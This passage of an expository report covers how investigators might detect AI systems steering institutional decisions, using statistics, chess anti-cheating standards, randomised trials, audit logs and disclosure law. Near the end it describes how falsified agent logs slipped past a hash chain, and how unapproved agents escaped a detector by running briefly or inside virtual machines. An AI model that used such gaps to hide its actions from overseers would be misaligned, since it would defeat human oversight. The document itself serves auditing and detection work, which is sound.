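The investigator also needs a base rate, which is how common AI steering is among comparable institutions. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the three findings are independent, their ratios multiply to 30, which raises the odds to 30 to 9. The probability that AI steers the agency is then 30/39, or about 77%.

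### One cause behind several findings

The agency may also have a new chief who wants reform. She sets deadlines, which speeds up responses. She tells staff to choose the lowest cost per household, which makes their decisions more consistent and perhaps closer to what a model would advise. All three findings would then share one cause, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would count it three times.

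The investigator should instead ask how often the three findings occur together. If they were independent, they would coincide at 18% of steered agencies (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6) and 0.6% of the others (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3). If reforming chiefs raise the rate at the other agencies to 3%, the joint ratio is only 6 (18/3), and the probability of steering is 40%. The second finding alone would give 36%, so the other two add very little.

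A pattern that the chief could not have caused, such as rulings that changed during an outage and changed back afterwards, would be much stronger evidence. If that pattern were ten times as likely with steering as without it, the probability of steering would rise from 40% to 87%.

Repeated results can also look more independent than they are. In the hedge fund study, Sheng and colleagues found that funds flagged as AI users in one quarter were more likely than others to be flagged in the next four, which they take as a sign that the measure detects real use. But a fund whose own strategy resembled ChatGPT's answers might also be flagged quarter after quarter, so four flags don't provide four times as much evidence as one.

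The ratios are untested judgements, like the security experts' ratings, because there are no confirmed cases of steering to count. If each of the three independent ratios could be half or twice its stated value, the 77% could be anywhere from 29% to 96%. An investigator can report a range of ratios, one of the formats in the University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty*.

The investigator must also define the two explanations. UK forensic guidance, *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, calls for at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions. "AI steers the agency" is too vague to be one of them, because a system that makes one strategic decision in twenty leaves different evidence from one that makes half of them.

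### Why base rates matter

With the same combined ratio of 30, the probability of steering would be 23% if the base rate were 1%, and 93% if it were 30%. Nobody knows the base rate for coastal agencies or any other kind of institution.

The hedge fund test shows how much a flag's reliability depends on how common AI use is. If the test misses no AI users and wrongly flags 3% of non-users, then 230 flags among 1,000 funds would include about 206 users and 24 non-users, so a flag would be right about 90% of the time. If only 4% of the funds used AI, the same test would flag 40 users and about 29 non-users, and a flag would be right 58% of the time. These figures apply to detecting AI use, not to detecting whether AI steers a fund's strategy.

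A dispute in online chess shows what can happen when an accuser ignores the base rate. In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, suggested that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura might have cheated, because Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 fast games. In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) calculated from the players' ratings that an honest Nakamura had a 2.9% chance of winning 45 of those 46 games.

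The 2.9% is the probability that Nakamura would produce such a streak if he were honest. Reading it as the probability that he was honest, given the streak, is the prosecutor's fallacy. Even if a cheat were certain to produce such a streak, the likelihood ratio would be only 35. Another former champion, Viswanathan Anand, had estimated that one online player in 10,000 cheats. On that base rate, Maharaj and colleagues put the probability that Nakamura was innocent at 99.65%. If one player in 500 cheats, it is 93.5%.

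### Searching until something fits

Nakamura objected that Kramnik had picked those 46 games from more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject this defence, citing a statistical principle that the reason someone stopped collecting data doesn't matter. But choosing the most striking stretch afterwards is different from deciding when to stop. There are 76 separate stretches of 46 games in 3,500. If Nakamura's opponents were always about as weak as they were in those 46 games, he would have had roughly a 90% chance of at least one such streak without cheating, so finding one would be almost no evidence that he cheated.

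In Silver's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who developed the main statistical test for cheating in chess, makes a similar point. If a miracle is a one-in-a-million event and people play a million games online every day, there will be a miracle every day.

An investigator of institutions could easily make the same mistake. Testing sixty coastal agencies for twenty signatures, each with a false positive rate of 5%, would produce about 60 false alarms even if AI steered none of the agencies. If the tests were independent, about 38 agencies would have at least one false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 1,200 tests below 5%, each test would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 24,000. Data from an agency that makes four strategic decisions a year could hardly ever meet that threshold.

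It is better to run fewer tests and choose them in advance. The European Chess Union's *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (2025) explains that Regan's screening test follows a fixed procedure and by default covers turns 9 to 60 of a game. This prevents anyone from picking out a run of moves because it happens to match a chess engine. An investigator could likewise choose the signatures, institutions and dates before looking at the decisions, and publish the number of tests along with the result. An investigator who finds a pattern by accident can test it on decisions made after the discovery.

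Checking one agency repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking many agencies does. Twelve independent quarterly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. *Chess Signatures of Play* avoids this with a running score whose limit on false alarms holds however often someone checks it. A running product of likelihood ratios can work this way. If AI isn't steering the agency and the ratios are correct, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

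### What a negative result is worth

A test may find no steering because it is weak. Suppose a test detects 20% of steered agencies and wrongly flags 5% of unsteered ones. It finds nothing at 80% of steered agencies and 95% of unsteered ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.84. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of steering from 10% to just under 9%. If the test detected 98% of steered agencies, the same result would lower it to about 0.2%.

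Steering that is too rare to detect can still be important. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026), two equally weak chess programs played each other while a much stronger one occasionally advised White. White's average score was about 0.51 without help, 0.71 with advice on one well-chosen move and 0.82 with advice on two. Advice on one move at a random point barely helped, so the timing made most of the difference. An AI system could similarly have a large effect on an institution that consults it on only the one or two decisions that matter most.

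A test can also miss steering because it measures the wrong thing. *Chess Signatures of Play* proves that a score based on how often a player finds the best move can't detect a cheat who uses an engine on the hardest positions and keeps the overall frequency normal. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which used earnings calls, may miss a fund that has ChatGPT analyse other documents. "We found no sign of steering" therefore means little unless the investigator also states how much steering the test could have detected.

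### The standard in chess

Chess has an explicit standard for convicting someone based on their choices. Regan's method estimates a player's strength from their moves and compares it with their official rating, as Oxera's *Computer move?* explains. The method expresses the gap as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the player's performance and what their rating predicts.

Under the *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) of FIDE, the international chess federation, a z-score above 5.00 in a face-to-face game or 4.25 online creates a presumption of cheating that the player must rebut. An honest player would exceed 5.00 in about one in 3.5 million performances and 4.25 in one in almost 100,000. A score of 2.50 can support other evidence, such as video.

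The thresholds take base rates into account. FIDE says that, given how often people cheat online, a score of 4.25 means odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. If every cheat would pass the threshold, this implies that roughly one online performance in 100 involves cheating. For face-to-face chess, the figure is about one in 3,500. In his slides, *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess*, Regan asks whether a player with a score of 3.10 is guilty and answers "Of course not." An honest player has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring that high, but in face-to-face chess the probability that the player cheated would still be no more than about 23%.

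Investigators of AI steering can borrow the structure of this standard, which requires stronger statistics when they are the only evidence than when they support other evidence. They can't borrow its numbers, because an outsider studying the coastal agency has no equivalent of a chess player's rating, which serves as a human baseline, or of FIDE's observed rate of cheating.

### A ladder of claims

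The claim that an institution uses AI is different from the claim that AI steers its strategy. Forensic scientists make a similar distinction. NIST's *Communicating forensic findings* (2024) separates questions about a trace's source, such as whether one tool made two scratch marks, from questions about what someone did, such as whether a suspect kicked a victim or only stood nearby. Lin writes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) that naming the party ultimately responsible for a cyberattack involves legal and political questions as well as factual ones.

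For AI and institutions, there are four main claims:

| Claim | Least evidence needed | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| AI was used | A trace with few other explanations, such as a planted phrase or a chatbot's leftover text, or an admission | Formulaic prose |
| AI supplied the option | A dated record of the AI proposing it before anyone at the institution did, or a match on an odd detail that people rarely produce unaided | A chatbot that gives the same answer today |
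| Staff usually ratify | Many recommendations paired with decisions, plus signs that nobody judged them independently, such as too little time to read them | A high rate of agreement |
| AI steers strategy | Strategic choices that change when the AI's output changes, with no other cause that fits | Heavy use, or steering of routine decisions |

OpenAI's citation marker in the MAHA report supports the first claim. Krafton's chat logs support the second and nearly support the fourth, but they don't show what the company would have done without the chatbot's plan.

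The claims on the ladder don't have to become true in order. An AI system can steer strategy by persuading staff who think hard about every decision, which would make the fourth claim true and the third false.

### How sure different people need to be

A false accusation can do lasting harm. Kramnik also publicly accused the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, who denied cheating. *Chess federation suspends former world champion* (Brown, 2026) quotes Naroditsky as saying that since the accusations, "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions". In July 2026 FIDE's ethics commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, for breaches that included unjustified public accusations. The commission could not fully assess his method for detecting cheating because it did not have all the details. Kramnik appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport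 scheduled a hearing for 4 December, according to Lenta.ru's *CAS назначил слушания по делу Крамника* (2026).

If an investigator wrongly announced that AI runs the coastal agency, villagers might refuse to leave a dangerous shore, and officials who had agonised over the decision would lose the public's trust. Other agencies might respond by hiding harmless uses of AI. Missing a real case could be worse, because the agency might move the wrong villages, and a fault in a shared model could affect sixty agencies before anyone noticed.

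How sure someone should be before acting depends on how harmful it would be to act wrongly and how harmful it would be to miss a real case. If those harms are A and M, acting makes sense when the probability of steering exceeds A/(A + M). For a regulator who can privately ask the agency for records, a needless request may waste a few days' work. If missing a real case would be nine times as harmful, the regulator should ask once the probability passes 10%. For a journalist, publishing a false accusation might be nine times as harmful as holding back a true one, which puts the threshold at 90%. At 40%, the regulator should ask for records, and the journalist should keep investigating or publish only the weaker claim that the agency uses AI.

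A court or tribunal that can punish people needs a high threshold too. FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2018) required "comfortable satisfaction", which is more than a balance of probability but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The 2024 rules equate this standard in chess with 99% to 99.9% confidence. They also treat private and public suspicions differently. During a competition, a player may privately tell an official about any suspicion, but making an allegation without reasonable grounds is an offence.

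Whatever the threshold, the finding should include the evidence and the level of confidence. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that when governments accused others of cyberattacks, only some of their statements mentioned evidence, and few gave a confidence level. In the scale that Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts from US intelligence, "high confidence" generally requires consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources with few information gaps, so three signatures that could all have the same cause don't meet that standard.

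The investigator could fairly say that the coastal agency's decisions have become faster, more consistent and closer to a commercial AI model's advice. The investigator estimates that this combination is about six times as likely if AI steers the agency as if it doesn't, but the new chief could have caused all three changes. The investigator should add that they tested only these three signatures and have not seen the agency change a strategic decision because its AI system's advice changed.

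## Asking for the records that would show who decided

Outsiders cannot tell from the records available to them what the Coastal Defence Agency's AI system recommended or what its staff would have chosen without it. The agency could record both as it makes each decision. A regulator may be able to demand those records, and a journalist or researcher can request them or press the agency to let an auditor see them. A refusal would be weak evidence of steering, because an agency has other reasons to keep its deliberations private.

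### The minimum set of records

Five records would make steering measurable.

| Record | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Dates when the agency introduced or changed its AI | Separates decisions made before and after each change |
| The system's recommendations, as given | Replaces guesses based on rerunning a similar model |
| The staff's own view, written before they see the recommendation | Supplies a human baseline for each decision |
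| The final decision | Shows whose view prevailed |
| Who set the system's aims and instructions | Separates steering by the system from steering through it |

The dates should show when the agency bought the system and when its model version or instructions changed, since those changes can alter what it recommends. The agency also has to save each recommendation when the system makes it, because it may be impossible to reproduce later. The saved copy should include the options the system considered and rejected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise advises developers of AI agents to log rejected plans.

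The record that institutions are least likely to have is probably what staff thought before they saw the AI's advice. Laboratory researchers collect this routinely. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the classic method, in which a participant makes a first judgement, sees the advice and then makes a final judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes two measures that such records allow: how often people agree with the AI, and how often they switch after seeing its advice.

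### An example with 200 decisions

Suppose two agencies each log 200 decisions. In both agencies, the staff's first view matches the AI system's recommendation in 150 cases, and the agency decides accordingly. In the other 50 cases, the staff's first view differs from the recommendation.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and system agree at first | 150 | 150 |
| Staff and system differ at first | 50 | 50 |
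| Disputes in which the final decision follows the system | 40 | 10 |
| Final decisions that match the system | 190 (95%) | 160 (80%) |
| Share of disputes the system wins | 80% | 20% |

Staff at Agency B won four out of five disputes with the system, though someone who saw only the 80% figure might conclude that the system runs the agency. The 150 cases where staff and the system agreed can't show who would have won a dispute. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, when a person's first decision matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

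If disputed cases are typical of the rest, the share of them that the system settled is an estimate of w, the share of all decisions it settles. The public record could only put bounds on w. With fifty disputes at each agency, w could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89% at Agency A and from 11% to 33% at Agency B. An agency that made 40 strategic decisions in a decade might have only ten disputes, and if the system settled eight of them, the range would be 49% to 94%.

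A high share doesn't prove that staff at Agency A merely ratified the system's decisions, because the system may have persuaded them with good arguments. To tell which happened, an auditor would need to know how long staff spent on each dispute and what reasons they gave for changing their minds.

### What the five records can still hide

The staff's first view may already reflect what they have learned from the system, so some of the 150 agreements may result from earlier steering. First views from the months before the agency introduced AI would help, if anyone wrote them down.

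Most of the disputes may also be about small matters. Suppose 40 of Agency B's 50 disputes were about repair contracts and the other ten were about which villages to move. If the staff's choice prevailed in all 40 and the system's choice in all ten, the system's choice would have prevailed in only 20% of disputes overall but in every strategic one. The agency should therefore label decisions as strategic or routine before anyone knows how they turn out.

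A system can also influence strategy by determining which questions people answer. If it flags the eastern shore for review every spring and never flags the harbour, staff could win every dispute about the eastern shore while the system still sets the agenda. The log needs to record who or what put each question on the agenda, and an auditor should separately ask staff which questions they would have put there.

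*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. Staff who already favour retreat may accept the system's cost estimates too readily, and those estimates could determine how many villages have to move.

### Withholding advice at random

Even the 40 disputes at Agency A that ended with the system's option could overstate its influence, because staff sometimes change their minds without advice. The agency could measure this by having the system produce a recommendation every time but showing it to staff in only half the cases, chosen at random. If the final decision matches the system's option in 80% of disputes when staff see the recommendation and in 10% when they don't, seeing it accounts for 70 of the 80 percentage points.

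#### A trial in a Wisconsin court

Researchers ran an experiment like this with a real judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, the judge holds a short hearing and either releases the person on a signed promise to return or requires cash bail. A simple points system called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The system is far less capable than a modern language model.

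In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. If the last digit was even, court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation, which the judge was free to ignore. If it was odd, staff still calculated the recommendation but gave the judge no printout. Assignment ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019.

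In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

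The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. If seeing the recommendation never led the judge to decide against it, it changed the decision in about 19% of the cases in which the two would otherwise have disagreed. The data are compatible with a share between about 6% and 32%. An outsider who looked only at the overall rate of cash bail would have missed this influence, because that rate hardly changed.

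#### What the trial could and could not identify

Ben-Michael and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the tool made decisions more accurate. This is hard to determine because nobody can observe how someone given cash bail would have behaved if released on a promise.

Randomisation lets the trial identify exactly how the tool changed the judge's error rate, but not the error rate itself. Suppose that, in both groups, the same unknown number of people in every hundred would commit no crime if released on a promise. If the judge releases 60 of these people without the tool and 63 with it, unnecessary bail must have fallen by three, whatever the unknown number is. The estimate assumes that the tool affects arrested people only through the judge's decision.

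The tool never made decisions alone, so its accuracy compared with the judge's can only be estimated as a range. When the judge required bail and the tool would have recommended release, what would have happened if the tool's recommendation had been followed is unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly improve accuracy. Their bounds were narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, a Meta language model they tested on the same information.

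Measuring steering is easier than measuring accuracy because it requires only the decisions and the recommendations, and the trial recorded both. But the result concerns routine rulings, and Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part. They also argue that a judge who sees the score in only some cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently. The trial could then underestimate how much the tool would influence a judge who always saw the score.

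Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 addressed how people adapt to it over time. They distinguish the effect of losing advice after long use from the effect of never having had it. Hiding the system's advice at the coastal agency now would measure only the effect of losing it.

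Their alternative randomises people instead of individual decisions. Some people always receive advice, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. One of their illustrations uses 20 decision-makers over five periods. Sixty coastal agencies could run this design, though a single agency board couldn't.

#### Whether it could work for strategy

Suppose staff would agree with the system 75% of the time without seeing its advice and 95% of the time after seeing it, as at Agency A. A trial would need about 130 decisions to detect a change in either direction with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the effect. The coastal agency would take 33 years to make that many strategic decisions, while sixty agencies together would take about seven months. If advice raised agreement only to 80%, as at Agency B, even sixty agencies would need more than twelve years. These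 figures assume that the decisions are independent.

A board might also reasonably refuse to hide advice about a decision that puts lives at risk. It could instead delay the advice until staff have studied the surveys and the director has recorded the option she would sign. The agency could then compare that option with her final decision in every case, without depriving anyone of a warning. This comparison wouldn't show how often she would have changed her mind without the advice, so the agency could hide it completely in some lower-risk cases to find out.

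The agency could also randomise parts of a large decision. It could always show staff the system's summary of the erosion surveys but randomly hide the system's preferred answers to some smaller questions, such as which cost forecast to use. In the Anthropic trial, the AI agent's leanings on smaller choices predicted most of the final recommendations, so a system may be able to influence strategy through its answers to these questions.

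### Checking that the records are true

An agency under suspicion has a reason to keep records that make it look good, so an auditor needs a precise claim to test and some evidence the agency didn't write.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "People set our strategy" fails this test. A claim that could pass is: "For every strategic decision in 2026, the director filed her preferred option with the auditor before anyone opened the system's recommendation."

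One confirmed exception would contradict that claim. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that the log contains every strategic decision, such as a match with the agency's published announcements. If a record is missing, the verdict is "undecidable". Even complete records would not show what the director understood when she approved something.

Many logs use a hash chain to reveal tampering. Each entry contains a code calculated from the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. An intact chain doesn't show that the entries are true or complete. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that approves or refuses AI agents' actions. When the database confirmed entries before storing them safely, crashes erased seven decisions, and every chain still passed its check. When the system stored each record before answering, Shaw found no missing decisions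 in 155,946 requests. That method limited one customer to about 58 decisions a second, which is far more than an agency needs for its strategic decisions.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether deliberately falsified logs could be detected. They altered the software that runs an AI agent so that it left the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The software's own hash chain detected none of the 28 falsifications, while a second log, kept outside that software, revealed all of them. Careful reading is much less reliable than a second log. In a separate test, panels of three people flagged only 37% of altered records, along with 10% of genuine ones.

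An AI supplier's usage records could serve as that second log. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. For the coastal agency, such copies could confirm what staff asked, what the system answered and when. But the supplier may eventually delete them, and they can't show whether the director read an answer. They are also less useful if the supplier is suspected of steering the agency, or if the agency runs a model on its own computers.

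### AI that the institution doesn't know about

An agency can keep perfect records of its official system and still miss the AI that influences its staff. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. It also cites a security company's estimate that organisations' security programmes detect only about a third of the AI in use.

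In a November 2026 study of AI agents that staff run on work computers without approval, Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows and tested it on 12 simulated agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as agents but connected to an ordinary online service instead of an AI model. Two rules based only on a program's behaviour flagged all three. The new detector, which also takes into account which service a program contacts, flagged none of the three and found every agent in most runs.

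An observer who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish the twins from agents, so telling them apart can be a problem even inside the institution's own computers. With better information, the detector improved but still missed some agents. In 15 of 40 scans, it caught an agent that connected only now and then. It missed one that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan, and another inside a virtual machine. The test used simulated agents on one computer, so it is better evidence of which kinds of agent can escape detection than of how many would escape in a real ministry.

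Unapproved AI could make the most valuable of the five records unreliable. If an official asks a personal chatbot about the eastern shore before writing her own view, some of the 150 agreements may show only that two AI systems gave the same advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment that suggests how much this could matter. Participants with one source of advice gave it a weight of 0.65 in their final forecasts when it came from the organisation's AI, and 0.55 when it came from a personal AI. The agency should ask staff to record any AI they used in forming their first view, and make it safe for them to answer honestly.

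### Confidentiality, cost and empty forms

Full records could reveal security plans, personal data or officials' private doubts about a minister's policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long logs are kept. An auditor could also read the coastal agency's records in confidence and publish only the number of decisions, the number of disputes and how many were resolved in the system's favor. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor. Because the agency makes only four strategic decisions a year, even these totals might reveal who disagreed about what.

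Recording first views mainly takes people's time. If ten officials each spend an hour writing down their view of each of four strategic decisions a year, the total is 40 hours. Doing the same for thousands of permits would take far longer, so the agency could record first views for every strategic decision and a random sample of routine ones.

Logging how often staff follow an AI system's advice can also change how often they follow it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) notes that employees care how others see them because those impressions can affect hiring, promotion and layoffs. Staff who know about the logging may reject good advice so that they look independent. Keeping individual names from managers would reduce that pressure.

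The opposite risk is that staff treat the first view as a formality. They might write "retreat, subject to further analysis" in thirty seconds, or look at the recommendation first and copy it. An auditor can check how long people had the documents before they wrote, and whether their reasons mention details of the case. If first views matched the system's recommendations 75% of the time in the first year and 98% in the third, staff might have learned from the system, begun copying it or stopped forming their own views. The auditor could then give them a few past cases that the system had never analysed and ask them to explain, without AI, what they would do.

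## Finding out what disclosure rules already reveal

An institution may refuse to hand over the minimum set of records, but some laws already require institutions to disclose how they use AI. Before asking for more, an investigator should find out what the required disclosures reveal, and in particular whether an institution that complied in full would have told outsiders who made its decisions.

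### Naming the decision-maker behind a trade

The closest precedent is a report that investment firms in Europe file on their trades. An EU regulation called MiFIR has required it since 2018, and the UK kept the requirement when it left the EU. The report has 65 fields, and field 57 identifies who within the firm made the investment decision.

The rule is in *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, part of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook. If "a person or computer algorithm" within a firm decides to buy or sell a specific financial instrument, the firm must identify that person or algorithm. It enters a national identifier, such as a passport number, for a person, or a code of its own for an algorithm. The code must be unique to that program or trading strategy, and the firm can't reuse it for another.

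A regulator could use these reports to calculate what share of a firm's trades its algorithms decided, and to see when a new algorithm first appeared. Economists had to infer such things from prices when they studied German petrol stations. However, the code identifying an algorithm doesn't show what kind it is, so it could be a language model or a simple rule.

#### Decisions that people and software share

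Field 57 accepts only one answer. When several people make a decision together, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. Under guidelines from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the firm similarly enters an algorithm's code if the algorithm was "primarily responsible". A newer EU rule for firms that deal in crypto-assets, reproduced in Springlex's *Identification of person or computer algorithm within the crypto-asset service provider* (2025), expressly mentions decisions that involve both a person and an algorithm.

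Suppose a fund makes 1,000 trades in a month. Its AI system places 200 of them by itself and recommends the other 800, which traders approve within seconds. If the fund holds traders primarily responsible for the trades they approve, its reports will attribute 20% of the trades to an algorithm, although the system's output determined all of them.

The reports can also exaggerate the role of software. A fund manager might decide to buy certain shares whenever they fall by 5%, and have a short program place the orders. The fund could then attribute all those trades to an algorithm, even though a person chose the strategy.

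Under ESMA's guidelines, recommendations and advice aren't investment decisions. If a firm recommends a share and its client decides to buy it, the client made the decision. That passage concerns advice from firms to clients, but a firm that reasoned the same way about advice from its own AI system would always name a trader as the decision-maker. ESMA takes a similar view of algorithmic trading in a separate briefing. An algorithm that only tells a trader about an opportunity doesn't qualify unless software also executes the trade.

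The word "responsible" causes a further problem. In *Investment and Execution Decision Maker*, a discussion on a trading industry forum, Erdly and Stagni (2017) thought a firm might be able to name a senior manager as the person responsible for an investment decision. This was only two practitioners' reading of the rules, but it shows how easily a question about who decided can become one about who is accountable. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the firm would be reporting formal authority. If the Coastal Defence Agency had to fill in field 57 for its retreat from the eastern shore, the director could truthfully enter her own name because she signed the decision.

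#### Who sees the reports

MiFIR's article on *Transaction reporting* (2016) requires reports to go to the financial regulator, so journalists, rivals and researchers learn nothing from them directly. The rule also covers only decisions to trade a specific instrument. If a fund decided to leave the Japanese market, the reports would show a long series of sales, each with its own decision-maker, but not who chose to leave.

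The rule is still in force in late 2026 and looks fairly secure. RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) notes that ESMA considered changing the detailed reporting standards but decided against it. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends merging several reporting systems into one, which it expects to take up to five years even if legislators act quickly. The report also lists fields whose accuracy regulators need not prioritise in the meantime, and field 57 isn't among them.

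The UK is making larger changes. According to the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime*, new rules will cut the number of fields from 65 to 52 on 3 April 2028. Trading venues file reports for firms outside the regime, many of them foreign. The FCA found that having to supply the personal details of decision-makers might be discouraging these firms from trading in the UK, so venues will be able to enter the code "NPEX" to show that a person made the decision without identifying them. Venues must still identify any algorithm that made the decision.

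An investigator of AI steering would lose little from this change, because whether a person or an algorithm made a decision matters more than which person made it. The FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), the legal text of the new rules, also requires venues to keep records of all orders, including unfilled ones, for at least five years and give them to the regulator on request.

### When a score counts as a decision

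Data protection law gives information to the people a decision affects. This information could be more useful to outsiders because those people are free to publish it. If an organisation makes decisions about someone solely by automated means, and the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to tell the person so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

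Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation can't escape this duty by having an employee give token approval to each decision. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. Outsiders still can't see whether the employee judged the case or only clicked "approve".

#### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a different way in which a human decision can depend on a machine. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information, arguing that the details were a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision.

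The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave applicants with nobody to ask how the score worked, because the bank didn't know and SCHUFA, which did, said it hadn't made the decision.

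This is the closest any of these rules comes to recognising real authority. The court considered how much the decision depended on the score, not just which organisation formally made it. But its test doesn't measure steering, because a court can decide that a bank draws strongly on a score without working out what the bank's staff would have done alone. Banks might refuse nearly everyone with a poor score because they follow SCHUFA, or because their own staff would have judged the same applicants to be bad risks.

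#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In February 2025 the same court explained how much an organisation has to reveal. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she couldn't afford it. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

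That kind of explanation is counterfactual, like the definition of steering, but it shows how the score depended on her data. An investigator of steering wants to know how the decision depended on the score, which is what mattered in the SCHUFA case. Someone would need to know both to trace a refusal from her data to the phone company's decision.

The court also ruled that a company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court. The regulator or court then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know.

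#### Why strategy falls outside

These rights apply to decisions about individuals. A villager on the eastern shore could use them if the coastal agency used software to calculate her compensation. She probably couldn't use them to ask who decided to abandon the sea wall, because that decision concerned a coastline and was based on erosion surveys, not her personal data. If two hundred villagers pooled the explanations they received, they might learn how the system valued their homes, but they still wouldn't know how much, if at all, those valuations influenced the director's choice between walls and retreat.

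Recent changes in the law have not removed this limit. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if humans have no "meaningful" involvement in it. The EU's AI Act gives individuals affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. That is close to what an investigator wants, but only those individuals have the right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems and rewording the GDPR's article on automated decisions.

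### Public registers of government AI

Anyone can read a public register of AI uses, and one could in principle cover a public body's strategic decisions. The US government has published lists of its agencies' AI uses since the early 2020s, and in April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to keep updating them every year. The 2024 list had more than 1,700 entries when first published, over twice as many as the year before.

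The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their systems, so the register doesn't cover the systems used in much of the government's most consequential strategy. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported AI uses.

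Each entry describes a tool and its purpose. The budget office's instructions come closer to addressing who made a decision. They define "high-impact" AI, which needs extra safeguards, as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that recommended moving four villages inland could well meet that definition. But the agency judges whether the output was a principal basis or only one input among many, and a director who believes she made up her own mind may honestly say it was only one input.

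The UK's algorithmic transparency records contain more detail. Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions that affect the public or deals directly with the public, with exemptions for matters such as national security. Each record describes how the tool fits into the decision process and what people review. A parliamentary committee reported that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025, which can't have covered more than a small part of the algorithms in use.

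Suppose the coastal agency publishes a complete and honest record, stating that an AI system reads erosion surveys and ranks options for the eastern shore, that staff review the ranking, and that the director makes the final decision. The record would be true whether the director had rejected the system's first choice in half of all cases or never. Registers describe how an institution intends to use a tool, so they can't replace a log of what the tool recommended and what people then decided.

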